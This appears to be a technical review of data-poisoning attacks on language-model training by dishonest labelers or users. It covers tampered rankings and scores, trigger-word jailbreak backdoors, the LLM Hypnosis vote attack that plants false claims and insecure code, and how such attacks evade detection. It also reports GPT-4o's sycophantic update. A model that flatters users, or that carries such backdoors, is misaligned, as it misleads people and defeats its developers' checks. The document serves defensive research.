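| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 (all) |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 bits | 3 (half) |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 bits | 8 (22%) |

The information in a ranking, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible orders, so one ranking of nine replies holds as much information as 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no choices. That is about half of what separate comparisons of all 36 pairs could hold, because a ranking rules out cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A. With four replies, a labeler could mark the six pairs in 64 ways, but only 24 of those fit a single order.

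If the labeler in the example moves D from last place to first, all three pairs that include D reverse and the other three stay the same. With nine replies, the same move reverses eight pairs. One dishonest ranking can therefore have the same effect as several label flips. The labeler still adds no text, because the model wrote every reply.

### How much a dishonest ranking counts

The number of reversed pairs overstates what the labeler gains, because honest rankings produce more pairs too. If everyone ranks nine replies, a saboteur who moves one reply from last to first reverses eight of the 36 pairs that each prompt contributes. That is a smaller share than in a dataset of single comparisons, where a saboteur who flips a comparison reverses the only pair the prompt contributes.

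The difference would matter more if a company mixed rankings with single comparisons and treated every pair as a separate training example. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling the pairs this way made the reward model overfit, because each reply appeared in up to $K-1$ separate updates. They instead kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that this also stops prompts with more replies from dominating training.

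In the linear model, each reversed pair still changes the gradient in proportion to its own $z$. After averaging over all pairs, moving a reply from last to first changes the gradient by $2/K$ times the average difference between that reply and its rivals. The change equals a full flip with two replies, half a flip with four and two ninths of a flip with nine. Reversing the entire order has the effect of about one flip.

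The saboteur's larger advantage is probably having more replies to choose from, because a longer list is more likely to contain the behaviour they want. If 5% of the model's replies show that behaviour, about 10% of pairs, 19% of sets of four and 37% of sets of nine will contain at least one such reply.

A labeler can also remove pairs from the training data. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between replies of similar quality and dropped the tied pairs, so a labeler could tie a good reply with a bad one and remove that comparison without recording a false preference.

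Rankings give the company more to check. Suppose honest labelers agree on 73% of pairs, as they did for InstructGPT, and that this rate is the same for every pair. If a malicious labeler moved the last of nine replies to first place and an honest labeler ranked the same replies, the two would agree on about 63% of pairs. With four replies, they would agree on only 50%. One such result proves little, but the company would need far fewer repeated prompts to notice a pattern than with single comparisons.

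There appear to be no published experiments in which an attacker tampers with rankings of three or more replies. Wang and colleagues' RankPoison, despite its name, flips the labels on pairs. The comparison between ranking and pairwise choice is therefore based on arithmetic.

### What a score can do that a choice cannot

A comparison records only which of two replies is better, whereas a rating gives each reply its own score. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset for training reward models, labelers score each reply from 0 to 4 separately on several qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. A helpfulness score of 4 means the reply is extremely helpful, and a 0 means it missed the point entirely.

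Suppose a company trains a reward model to predict these scores by minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}(r - s)^2$, where $r$ is the model's prediction and $s$ is the labeler's score. In a linear model, a dishonest score changes the gradient by the honest score minus the dishonest one, multiplied by the reply's features. The labeler therefore controls both the size and the direction of the change, but only the direction in a comparison.

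The labeler can also score a bad reply too high without ranking it above a better one. This matters most for features that both replies in a pair share. If every reply to questions about running shoes names the same brand, comparing those replies can't reward the mention. Scoring them 4 when they deserve 2 does reward it, because the reward model is also trained on scores for replies to other prompts that name no brand.

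If a labeler lowers the scores of all replies to a prompt by the same amount, their order doesn't change, so in principle RLHF favours the same replies as before. The attack has more effect if the company uses the scores directly, for example by keeping only highly rated replies as demonstrations, or if it trains with KTO, where a thumbs-down affects training even if there is no better reply to the same prompt.

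Companies also have reason to distrust raw scores because honest people use scales differently. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which includes a dataset of human ratings of simulated robots, warns that comparing raw scores across people may be inappropriate without some adjustment. One simple adjustment, subtracting each labeler's average score, cancels the effect of someone who marks everything down, but not of someone who marks down only replies on one subject.

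### Distorting one quality

If labelers score several qualities separately, a saboteur can lie about one and score the rest honestly. Suppose a company has labelers score four qualities from 0 to 4 and prefers the reply with the higher average. One reply deserves 4 on everything, and the other deserves 4 on truthfulness and 3 on the rest, an average of 3.25. If the saboteur gives the better reply 0 for truthfulness, its average falls to 3 and the company prefers the worse reply, even though seven of the eight scores are honest.

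*PoisonBench* provides the closest experimental evidence. It used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores replies separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. For each trait, the researchers took pairs in which one reply scored higher on that trait, reversed the preference and added a trigger to the prompt. They favoured pairs whose replies were similar in overall quality, to make the change hard to see. They then used DPO to train 22 models on data in which 5% of the pairs had been tampered with.

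The table shows how many points each quality fell on prompts with the attacker's trigger, compared with a model trained on clean data. Scores come from ArmoRM, a public reward model. For reference, Llama 3 8B scored about 63 for helpfulness and 71 for truthfulness in a related test on prompts without the trigger.

| Quality attacked | Average fall over 22 models | Smallest and largest fall |
|---|---|---|
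| Helpfulness | 42.8 | 21.2 to 57.7 |
| Instruction-following | 36.9 | 15.3 to 47.5 |
| Truthfulness | 11.9 | 1.9 to 20.1 |
| Honesty | 5.3 | 0.2 to 11.6 |

Truthfulness and honesty were much harder to damage than helpfulness, possibly because the two replies in a pair often differ less in truthfulness, which would make $z$ smaller along that direction. Without the trigger, the scores typically changed by less than 2%.

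The attacker in this experiment had more control than a labeler who only rates replies, because the attack also put a trigger in the prompts. It also reversed whole pairs instead of altering scores, and many dishonest scores would change a rating too little to reverse a pair. Still, the results suggest that a saboteur would find it easier to make a model unhelpful than untruthful.

The only direct test of tampering with numeric ratings seems to be a small one in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025). They trained a linear reward model on HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, using 30 features that another language model extracted from the text. They rescaled the scores from 0 to 4 to run from -1 to 1 and multiplied each reply's features by its score, so a 4 pushes the model fully towards a reply's features, a 0 pushes it fully against them and a 2 has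 no effect.

Bose and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the damage an attacker could do by watching the model after every update and submitting the most damaging item, features included, within a size limit. No labeler could do this. The study found that poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate, left the reward model vulnerable. It did not train a language model with this reward model, so the test is weak evidence of how far a dishonest labeler could change a chatbot's behavior.

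### One score among several labelers

Companies often ask several people to score the same reply and then average the scores. If three labelers would all honestly give a reply 6 out of 7, but one dishonestly gives it 1, the average falls from 6 to 4.33. With five labelers, it falls to 5. In general, one dishonest labeler among $n$ shifts the average by the difference between their false score and their honest one, divided by $n$.

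A majority vote can overrule a lone saboteur, but an average always includes the saboteur's score. If two of three labelers score a reply 6 and the saboteur scores it below 3, its average falls below 5, and it loses to a rival reply whose honest scores average 5.

The median of 6, 6 and 1 is still 6, so a company that used medians would be unaffected in this case. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a similar safeguard. It collected three to five judgements of how strongly people preferred one reply to another and averaged the three that agreed most. This rule discards an extreme judgement when there are four or five, but with only three it discards nothing. Even with five, the rule only limits a saboteur's influence, because a dishonest score within the normal range of disagreement can still be included in the average.

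A company can also estimate each labeler's habits. *BayesJudge* (2026) does this with a statistical model, tested on 1,000 synthetic items with two ordinary human labelers, two AI judges and one saboteur who always chose the first option. The model identified the saboteur's pattern almost perfectly, and its uncertainty about the items barely changed. But a saboteur who always gives the same answer is the easiest kind to find, and the test doesn't show how the method would handle a labeler who lies about only one subject.

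The difference between averages and medians also appears in theory. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied comparisons from $k$ labelers, each with their own linear reward function. They proved that under one existing method, which tries to maximise the labelers' average satisfaction, a single labeler who misreports their preferences can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, the labeler exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. This resembles the earlier brand-feature example, where no honest labels opposed the push.

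Their alternative estimates a separate set of weights from each labeler's comparisons and takes the median of each weight across labelers. Under extra assumptions, this leaves labelers with little to gain from lying, provided each has judged enough varied replies. But a method that removes every incentive to lie can, in the worst case, achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction.

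### Many small ratings: the GPT-4o update

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes are the simplest kind of rating. In April 2025 they helped to change GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

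Users voted for replies they liked, and OpenAI's two accounts describe no attempt to manipulate the votes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI lists such votes among its training signals and says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it adds that the update introduced a new reward signal based on the votes, alongside changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that the votes probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

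Other user feedback has a similar bias. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would give a reply a "Love" reaction. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate across ten past updates, but the paper recommends combining it with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Used alone, it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

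The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that many small ratings can shift a deployed model when they share a bias. It is much weaker evidence about a single dishonest labeler, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report how much of the shift came from the votes. One person's votes would also be a tiny share of the total, although a user who chooses the prompts as well can concentrate those votes on one subject, as the attacker did in *LLM Hypnosis*.

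The episode is more informative about detection. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Its release process had no test for sycophancy at the time.

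## Prompt writing and red-team conversations: the trigger-word experiment

A labeler who writes prompts chooses what the model responds to, while other people or programs supply and judge the answers. In a red-team conversation, one worker writes the prompts and judges the answers. The attacker has both roles in the best-known experiment on dishonest labelers, by Rando and Tramèr.

### What a prompt writer can do alone

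A dishonest prompt writer can add an odd string to prompts, write too many or too few prompts about a subject, or word prompts so that the model tends to reply in a certain way, but these methods don't let the writer choose which reply training favours. Suppose the writer adds a secret word to requests for dangerous information, hoping the model will learn to comply whenever the word appears. If an honest labeler then prefers the refusal, their choice trains the model to refuse when the word appears.

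Leading prompts have the same weakness. In the earlier example with a brand feature, suppose the writer words 100 prompts so that one reply in each pair names the product and the two replies are otherwise equal. If the writer also judged the pairs, each judgment would raise the brand weight by 0.5 at the start of training, for a total of 50. Honest judges with no opinion about the product would choose it about half the time, so most of the changes would cancel. The net change would typically be about 5, and it would be equally likely to favor or disfavor the product.

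Skewing the mix of subjects is probably a weak attack for one person. A worker who writes 4% of the prompts can remove at most 4% of the coverage by avoiding a subject, although this could matter for a subject that few others write about.

Research on simpler systems also suggests that this kind of attack is less effective when the labels are correct. Security researchers call a tampered item "clean-label" when its label or answer is correct. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used only clean-label items in some of its attacks on models trained to follow instructions. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) notes that clean-label attacks on text classifiers typically need a much higher poisoning rate than attacks with false labels.

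### Experiments that come close to prompt writing alone

No published experiment appears to have tested a labeler who tampers with prompts while honest people judge the replies. Two come close, but both used a program to judge the replies.

*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who could only supply prompts, as a user does when a company collects user prompts for reinforcement learning. The attacker could not alter the reward models, which were public text classifiers that scored replies for being inoffensive or positive. In one test, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 4,000 prompts and tampered with 40 of them (1%), all containing a politician's name as the trigger. Another classifier then scored the toxicity of the model's replies from 0 to 1. The average was 0.254 for prompts with the name and 0.078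 for prompts without it, compared with 0.074 and 0.079 before the attack.

That is a large change for 40 prompts, but the effect did not grow steadily with the amount of tampering. The score with the trigger was 0.179 at a poisoning rate of 5%, 0.184 at 10% and 0.217 at 50%. The effect also depended on the choice of prompts. In a test on a GPT-3-style model with three other trigger words, randomly chosen prompts containing the trigger had almost no effect, while prompts that the researchers had optimised on a separate model made replies to triggered prompts 24% to 89% more toxic than replies to ordinary ones. The optimised prompts drew out toxic replies that the reward model mistakenly scored well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack depends on how well the reward model detects toxic text, and that stronger language models might reject many of the prompts.

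*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on a newer kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's final answer to a maths, science or coding problem. The researchers mixed 200 prompts and reference answers supplied by the attacker with 8,000 to 13,000 honest problems, then trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. When harmful requests included the trigger, the attack success rate was 60% to 76%, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained only on honest problems. On prompts without the trigger, the attacked models' safety scores were within about half a point of those of the models trained without the attacker's data.

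An ordinary labeler would struggle to copy this, because Guo and colleagues chose the 200 prompts by testing many candidates on other public models. When they left out one step of this selection, the success rate on one benchmark fell from 59% to 9%. The triggers were also long instructions, which the researchers concede are easier to detect than a single word.

The program in this experiment checks only whether the final answer is right, so harmful text elsewhere in the reply doesn't lower the model's reward. The reward models in the earlier experiment did check for harmful text but often missed it. Prompt writing alone can therefore give a malicious labeler substantial influence when the judge checks only the final answer or often misses harmful text. It probably gives very little when a person reads both replies and prefers the safer one.

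### One worker with the prompt and the vote

Rando and Tramèr (2023; conference version 2024) considered a red-team worker who both writes prompts and labels the replies. The worker writes a request for harmful content, ends it with a secret word and marks the more harmful of two replies as the better one. The attacker wants a chatbot that behaves safely until someone adds the word to a request, and then complies even on subjects the attacker never wrote about. They call this a universal jailbreak backdoor. It is more ambitious than the aim of much earlier work, which was to make a model speak badly of one company or person.

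Rando and Tramèr simulated the malicious worker by editing the roughly 42,500 comparisons in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data. They picked a random share of these, added the trigger to the end of each prompt, and swapped the preferred and rejected replies. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the preferred replies, including the tampered ones, and applied reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the comparisons. They write that the attack also works if the supervised stage uses only clean data.

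Editing stored data made the attack weaker than real sabotage in one way and stronger in another. The researchers swapped the labels without reading the replies, so where the original worker had judged badly, the swapped label favoured the safer reply. A real saboteur would avoid that mistake. But to reward harm during a live conversation in Anthropic's set-up, a saboteur would have had to mark the safer reply as the more harmful one. The conversation would then have continued from the safer reply, probably leaving fewer harmful replies to reward later.

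### The reward model gives way quickly

The table shows how often the reward model scored the safer reply above the more harmful one on about 2,200 test comparisons, with and without the trigger.

| Data tampered with | Comparisons | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
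| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

With 212 tampered comparisons, the 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts fell from 73.3% to 42.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a developer who tested it without knowing the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

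The floor of about 27% is the agreement expected from a model that reversed all its rankings, because the untampered 7B model agrees with the human labels 73% of the time. When the trigger was present, tampering with 10% of the data therefore reversed the model's judgement almost completely, and tampering with 0.5% moved agreement about two thirds of the way from 73% to 27%.

The attacker needed no inside knowledge for this. Rando and Tramèr also tried tampering only with the comparisons in which the two replies differed most in harmfulness, according to a clean reward model. This worked slightly worse than choosing comparisons at random at a 0.5% tampering rate (49.1% accuracy on triggered prompts) and better at 3% (29.0%). Tampering only with conversations about murder showed a similar pattern. Six other triggers, including a single symbol, worked about as well as the original.

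### The chat model resists longer

Rando and Tramèr used the 7B reward models to train chat models of both sizes. They then generated replies to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored them for harmfulness with a clean reward model.

The backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the comparisons, about 2,130, had been tampered with, which is ten times the amount that was enough to corrupt the reward model. This threshold was the same for both model sizes, and the backdoor was stronger at 10%.

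The attack worked with only 3% of the data tampered under either of two conditions. The first was that reinforcement learning made two passes over the prompts instead of one, though the attack worked less well than with 5% and one pass. Two passes at 3% include as many triggered prompts as one pass at 6%, so the share of tampered data seems to matter more than how often the trigger appears. The second was that the tampered conversations were all about murder, but the resulting backdoor had only a limited effect on other subjects. Training the model to be helpful as well as harmless made no difference.

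The obstacle is the one that Rando and Tramèr expected: the attacker can neither write nor judge the replies that reinforcement learning rewards. The attacker's influence has to pass through both the reward model and the chat model, and each can weaken it. If training ran until it could improve no further, the odds of a harmful reply $y_h$ against a safe one $y_s$ would be

$$\frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)}{\pi(y_s \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_h) - r(x,y_s))/\beta}$$

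with $\beta$ again setting the penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that the starting model gives a harmful reply to 1% of triggered prompts. If the reward model prefers the harmful reply by a margin of 1, the final share is only 2.7%. With a margin of 5 it is 60%. The accuracy figures in the table count a narrow preference and a wide one alike, so a reward model can have its rankings reversed and still barely change the chatbot. Rando and Tramèr found that the margins grew as they tampered with more data.

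In real training, the algorithm also learns only from replies that the model writes. If the model writes one reply to each prompt, and 1% of its replies to triggered prompts are harmful, then 212 triggered prompts would produce about two harmful replies to reinforce, and 2,130 would produce about 21. More tampering gives the algorithm more harmful replies to learn from and a larger reward for each, which may be why the backdoor seems to appear rather suddenly. Rando and Tramèr suggest another cause, that RLHF copes well with wrong labels because human judgements are noisy. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reward model trained on the same noisy labels was already corrupted at 0.5%.

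DPO has no such intermediate step, which may be why Pathmanathan and colleagues needed less tampered data with DPO when they chose which pairs to tamper with. In Rando and Tramèr's tests, supervised fine-tuning alone did not produce a backdoor that carried over to new subjects.

A 5% threshold is hard for one worker to reach. One of Anthropic's regular workers, at 4% of the data, would have produced about 1,700 of the harmlessness comparisons. Tampering with all of them would still fall short of 5%, so two such workers would have to work together. If the threshold were 3%, one worker would need to tamper with three quarters of their comparisons. Rando and Tramèr describe the higher rates as likely impractical.

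The poor quality of the trained models is another reason for caution. In the sample replies that Rando and Tramèr published, the untampered model often answered a harmful request with "Sorry, what?" After 10% of the data was tampered with, the larger of the two models often answered triggered requests with only "Sure thing!", and both answered many ordinary harmful requests with only an ellipsis. Empty replies are harmless, so the average harmlessness score on ordinary prompts held up. But the replies had become useless, as anyone who read a few of them would have noticed.

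### How the assumptions have held up

Rando and Tramèr assumed that the company doesn't check for dishonest labels and uses the same prompts for reward model training and reinforcement learning. Their models were small even for 2023.

A company that checks its data for odd strings would have a good chance of finding this attack, but such checks are much weaker against triggers that look like normal writing. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how surprising a prompt looks to a language model, and found that adding Rando and Tramèr's trigger raised this measure by 59%, while using ordinary angry sentences as triggers raised it by only 2.7%. The paper also tested six existing defences against a backdoor triggered by angry sentences, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 10% of the data tampered with. The most effective defence cut the attack success rate from 79.5% to 53.7%,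 and the other five left it at about 70% or higher.

A developer can also search the finished model for hidden triggers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at a 2024 conference on secure machine learning in which teams tried to recover the triggers from several backdoored models. The organisers released the models and datasets so that others could test detection methods.

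If the company's reinforcement learning prompts don't come from its labelers, the trigger never appears during that stage, and the corrupted reward model has no triggered replies to score. The backdoor then has no obvious way to reach the chat model except through the supervised stage. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with only customer prompts in the reinforcement learning stage, so this attack would probably have failed there.

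Anthropic reused its labelers' prompts, but they made up only about 27% of the prompts at this stage. If 5% of the labelers' prompts had contained a trigger, the trigger would have appeared in about 1.4% of all prompts at this stage, compared with 5% in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. Nobody seems to have tested whether the attack still works at that lower rate.

The models that Rando and Tramèr tested were small and old. The two sizes they tried behaved alike, and *PoisonBench* found, across about twenty models trained on preference pairs, that larger models were not inherently more resistant to poisoning. The evidence on newer models is mixed.

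Dutta and colleagues reran the original trigger with PPO on Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The attack success rate on both models was about 62% when they tampered with 1% of the data and about 70% when they tampered with 10%. The apparent threshold is much lower than 5%, but they tampered only with requests involving violence and tested on such requests. Narrow attacks like this also needed less data in the original study. They also tuned the training settings on runs that included the trigger attack. Both models gave harmful replies to nearly a quarter of normal inputs, which suggests that their safety training was already weak.

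Guo and colleagues compared attacks on three training methods and found the RLHF attack the least effective. They followed Rando and Tramèr's recipe, tampering with 5% of the harmlessness comparisons, and concluded that the corrupted reward model's signal was too weak to change the chat model much.

The question is still open for large models. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (November 2026) tested its own method on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but tested the RLHF attack only on the original Llama 2 7B, because the released code and models are for that model. There appears to be no published test of the full two-stage attack on a model close to the size of current commercial ones.

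The replies in the Anthropic data came from Anthropic's 2022 models, not from the LLaMA models being trained. Rando and Tramèr note that the attack might work differently if the workers talked to the model that their choices were training. A saboteur could then learn which requests draw harmful replies from it. But the model would become safer with each round of training, so the saboteur would find fewer harmful replies to reward.

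### Why harmful text raises no suspicion

In most other tasks, a dishonest worker has to hide harmful content. Someone who wrote hundreds of requests for weapons advice in a project about cooking questions would stand out. In red-teaming, the company pays people to write such requests and expects some harmful replies, because it needs examples to train the model against. So, as Rando and Tramèr point out, searching for harmful prompts or replies can't reveal this attack.

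An honest comparison in such a dataset can contain the same kinds of text as a tampered one, but the tampered comparison marks the harmful reply as better and has the trigger in its prompt.

As with plain comparisons, wrong labels are hard to find by relabeling at random. If a worker with 1,700 harmlessness comparisons tampered with 212 of them, the company would need to relabel almost 900 for the drop in agreement to equal two standard errors.

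The trigger makes the attack much easier to detect. If the company noticed a strange word that kept appearing in one worker's prompts and relabeled only those items, agreement would be 37% instead of Anthropic's usual 63%, and about 14 items would show a difference of the same strength. The useful check is therefore to compare each worker's vocabulary with everyone else's and then look at the labels on whatever stands out. This takes little work for a rare word, but a common word or an ordinary phrase may not stand out, and the company would be back to relabeling at random.

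Red-team work also gives a saboteur a plausible excuse. Workers are supposed to try unusual wording to get past a model's safeguards, so a strange string at the end of a request could look like an honest attempt. The false label is harder to explain, because a worker who draws out a harmful reply is supposed to report it as harmful.

### Separating prompt writers from judges

The arithmetic strongly favours Rando and Tramèr's suggestion that one person write the prompt and another judge the replies, but they did not test it, and it seems no one else has.

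A single saboteur who writes prompts can put the trigger in the data. If someone else judges the replies, though, the labels are honest, and training ties the trigger to the safer reply. A saboteur who only judges can flip labels but can't add a trigger.

Two accomplices would do little better if the company assigned the work at random. Suppose each writes 4% of the prompts and judges 4% of the pairs, nobody judges their own prompts, and both put the same trigger in every prompt they write. Each would judge only about 4% of the other's prompts, and honest people would judge the rest, mostly favouring the safer reply. To make the trigger favour harmful replies, accomplices would need to judge nearly half of the triggered pairs, and therefore do nearly half of all the judging. They would need somewhat less in practice, because honest judges also make mistakes. If people judged their own prompts,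 the same two accomplices could tamper with 8% of the data, well above the 5% that the full attack needed.

The main drawback of having someone else judge the replies is that a second person has to read every conversation, which exposes more people to disturbing material. Separate judges might also be a little worse, if Bai and colleagues were right that good dialogue writers make good judges. The red-team worker could still choose which reply the live conversation continues from, while a second person labels the pairs afterwards and only those labels go into training. The company could limit the extra reading by relabeling only part of the data and discarding the work of anyone whose choices differ sharply from the second person's.

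Separating prompt writing from judging protects the model only as far as the judge recognises harm. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues, the attacker had no control over the judging, but the attacks still worked because the judge was a program that missed the harm or did not check for it. A company that replaced the human judge with a cheap classifier would lose much of the benefit of separating the two tasks.

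## Prompts with thumbs-up votes: the LLM Hypnosis experiment

The worker in Rando and Tramèr's attack both wrote the prompt and judged the reply, and used this to plant a trigger for behaviour the model had been trained to avoid. A labeler who can do both might instead want the model to repeat a specific false claim. Someone who only judges replies can't do this, because the model wouldn't make the claim unprompted. Hillel and colleagues, from MIT and IBM Research, tested whether the right prompt removes that limit. They posted their first version in July 2025 and presented a revised one at a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026.

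The attacker in this experiment is an ordinary chatbot user who can write prompts and vote replies up or down, but can't type or edit a reply. The company periodically trains the model on all users' votes. The attacker wants the updated model to give other users a false answer, for example about what an invented animal is.

### How a prompt can stand in for a written reply

A chatbot will usually repeat text that a user gives it, so an attacker can choose the wording of replies that the model generates. The attacker's prompt leads the model to reply with one of two statements, a harmless one or the false claim, more or less at random. The attacker votes the false claim up when it appears and can vote the harmless statement down.

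This affects more than the attacker's one odd prompt, because training on one prompt also changes the model's answers to similar ones. Hillel and colleagues therefore wanted the attacker's prompt to resemble the question other users would ask. They also wanted the model to have a reasonable chance of producing the false claim, but not to produce it every time.

### Why the effect is strongest when the model is undecided

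The researchers trained their models with KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues designed for simple good-or-bad signals, partly because these are cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, the loss on one vote is

$$\ell = 1 - \sigma\big(f\,\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y) - z_0(x)\,]\big)$$

where $f$ is $1$ for a thumbs-up and $-1$ for a thumbs-down. The term $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the logarithm of how much more likely the reply has become than it was in the reference model, and $z_0(x)$ measures how far the model's answers to that prompt have drifted overall.

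Suppose the attacker's prompt has only two possible replies, and the model gives the false one with probability $p$. Let $h$ be the log-odds of the false reply, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. At the start of training, $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ are both zero. A thumbs-up on the false reply then pushes $h$ up by $\frac{\beta}{4}(1-p)$, and a thumbs-down on the harmless reply pushes it up by $\frac{\beta}{4}p$. Since the false reply appears with probability $p$ and the harmless one with probability $1-p$, the average push per prompt is

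$$\frac{\beta}{4}\big[\,p(1-p) + (1-p)p\,\big] = \frac{\beta}{2}\,p(1-p)$$

The push from a vote is largest when $p$, the probability that the model gives the false reply, is one half. When $p$ is 1%, the push is about a twenty-fifth as large. If the model never gives the false reply, the attacker has nothing to vote up, and if it always does, a vote can't make the reply more likely.

The result depends on measuring influence per prompt. A single thumbs-up moves $h$ almost twice as far on a reply with a 1% chance as on one with a 50% chance, but the attacker would have to submit about 100 prompts to see the rarer reply once. An evenly split prompt mainly saves work, which matters to someone who can complete only a limited number of items.

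Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found a similar pattern in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each prompt several times and training favours the answers that score above average. In their simplest case, with one good and one bad type of answer and a grader that makes no mistakes, training also pushes the model hardest when it gives each type half the time, and can't create an answer that the model never gives. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that a model learns most from problems it solves about half the time.

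Getting a model to vary between the attacker's reply and other replies doesn't seem hard. On their workshop poster, Hillel and colleagues report that an attack prompt produced the attacker's reply from GPT-5 43% of the time, from Qwen 2.5 47% of the time and from Zephyr-7B 68% of the time. By the formula above, all three rates give at least 87% of the largest possible push. The GPT-5 figure covers only this first step, because the researchers could not train GPT-5 on the votes.

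### What writing the reply is worth

The main experiment compared an attacker who could write replies with one who could only prompt and vote. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, on 2,000 items. They tampered with 200 of these (10%) and took the rest from UltraFeedback to stand in for honest users' votes. The false claims were about invented creatures, such as an African jungle animal called a "wag".

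They tested the trained model on questions with two possible answers, the false claim and an answer that an untampered model might give. The score is the share of questions on which the model gave the false claim the higher probability.

| What the attacker controlled | False claim chosen |
|---|---|
| Nothing (model before training) | 5% |
| Prompt and vote | 51% |
| Prompt and vote, with the users' likely question added to the prompt | 65% |
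| Prompt, reply and vote | 97% |

An attacker limited to prompts and votes therefore achieved between half and two thirds of the gain from full control, with the same number of tampered items. Including the question in the prompt added 14 points, which is consistent with the change carrying over better between similar prompts.

Writing the reply explains only part of the gap between 65% and 97%. The attacker with full control could also attach the false claim directly to the plain question, whereas the other attacker had to add text to the prompt to make the model produce the claim. In practice, a labeler who writes the reply gets both advantages, because they don't need the extra text.

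None of these attacks did much damage to the model's general knowledge. Its score on a short test of many subjects was 63.2% before training, 62.9% after the attack with full control, and around 60% after the attacks that used only prompts and votes. A developer who relied on a test like this would not have noticed the attacks.

### False news and insecure code

Hillel and colleagues then tested claims about real institutions, using four false financial headlines about Apple, the US stock market, the Federal Reserve and unemployment. The share of questions on which the model preferred the false headline rose from 34% to 80.7%, so the attack added about 47 points. (The poster gives the final figure as 86.7%.) The researchers attribute the high starting rate to the weakness of a model this small, which tends to make things up.

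LLM Hypnosis also varied the number of tampered items from 0 to 1,000 and the number of ordinary ones from 0 to 10,000, with 240 training runs for each combination. The score rose steadily through 10 and 100 tampered items and reached 75% to 87% with 250 to 1,000. So an attacker doesn't need thousands of votes to affect this test.

Adding more ordinary votes weakened the attack only a little. With 2,000 ordinary items, adding 1,000 tampered ones raised the score from about 27% to 85%, a gain of 58 points. With 10,000 ordinary items, the same 1,000 raised it from 32% to 73%, a gain of 41 points, even though the tampered share of the data had fallen from a third to an eleventh. As in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of tampered items seems to matter more than their share.

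However, the ordinary items were about other subjects, and Zephyr had already trained on the same dataset, so these items gave the model little reason to reject the false headlines. Honest votes on the same subject would be a much harder test of the attack. Rad and colleagues' analysis suggests that the attacker would then need more than half of the votes on that subject. They measure a grader by $J$, the chance that it rewards a good answer minus the chance that it rewards a bad one, and learning reverses when $J$ falls below zero. If a share $q$ of the votes are malicious and the rest are correct, then $J = 1 - 2q$, which is negative when $q$ is above one half. When they used deliberately faulty grading to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code, the model improved when $J$ was above zero and got worse when $J$ was below zero.

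Only the attacker votes on replies about an invented animal. Many people ask about the Federal Reserve, so an attacker would probably need far more votes to plant false claims about it than the experiment suggests.

The third target was computer code. The attacker wanted the model to write programs that connect to a financial website without checking that the site is genuine, which would let a criminal intercept the data. The attacker voted up the insecure version and voted down the secure one. In the first version of the study, the researchers trained the model on 5,000 items and tampered with 40% of them. The model then preferred the insecure code on 53% of multiple-choice questions, up from 3% or less before training. When it had to write the code itself, 60% of its answers were insecure.

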